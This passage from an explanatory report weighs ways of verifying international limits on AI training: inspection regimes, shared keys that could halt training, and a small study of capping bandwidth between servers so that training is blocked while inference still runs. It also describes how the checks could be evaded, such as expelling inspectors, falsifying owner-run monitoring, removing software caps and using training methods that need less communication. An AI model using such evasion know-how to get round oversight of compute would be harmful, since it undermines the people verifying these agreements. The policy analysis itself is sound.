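Gan's model includes the money countries spend on monitoring but not the danger of revealing secrets to a rival. If governments care about secrecy as much as they have in past arms control talks, they might abandon an agreement sooner than the model predicts, or never sign it.

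Inspection also does little to stop a government that breaks the agreement openly. Such a government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. Other governments would then have to rely on sanctions, restarting their own programs, or disabling the chips. Finke mentions proposals for each member to hold keys to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt training by withholding its key. But he assumes in his own recommendations that no such system exists.

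### Slower links between servers

Training usually requires much more communication between servers than inference does, so capping the bandwidth between servers could prevent training while still allowing inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small test of this idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026). They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit link. The servers exchanged an average of about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference, roughly 100,000 times less.

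They also tested models that generate images and videos, since these produce larger files than text models. Image generation came closest to the proposed cap of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. The cap would therefore have allowed all the inference they tried, but it would make ordinary training extremely slow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a reasonable cap could slow training by a factor of 100, so a 14.5-day run would take about four years.

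Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four chips, a very small sample of what happens in a commercial data center. They also used small models and did not test the experiments that use most of a developer's research compute. Their monitoring software ran on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could have falsified the results. Training methods that need less communication also weaken such caps.

The main commercial drawback is the time a server would need to receive a model before running it. At 1 megabyte per second, loading the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 would take almost six days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional large transfers, or sending each model through a trusted server that checks it first. A capped site would also be much less useful for permitted AI training and perhaps for scientific work such as weather simulation, which they did not test.

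This proposal would expose less confidential information than the others. Inspectors would need to know only how much data passed between servers, and the servers' owner could encrypt the contents. The traffic might still reveal something about which models were running, but not the training data or customers' messages.

Engineers could install a software cap in a few weeks, but a government could remove it as soon as it decided to break the agreement. Slower cables and network cards would cost more to install, but replacing them throughout a large data center would take time, which would delay even a government that broke the agreement openly.
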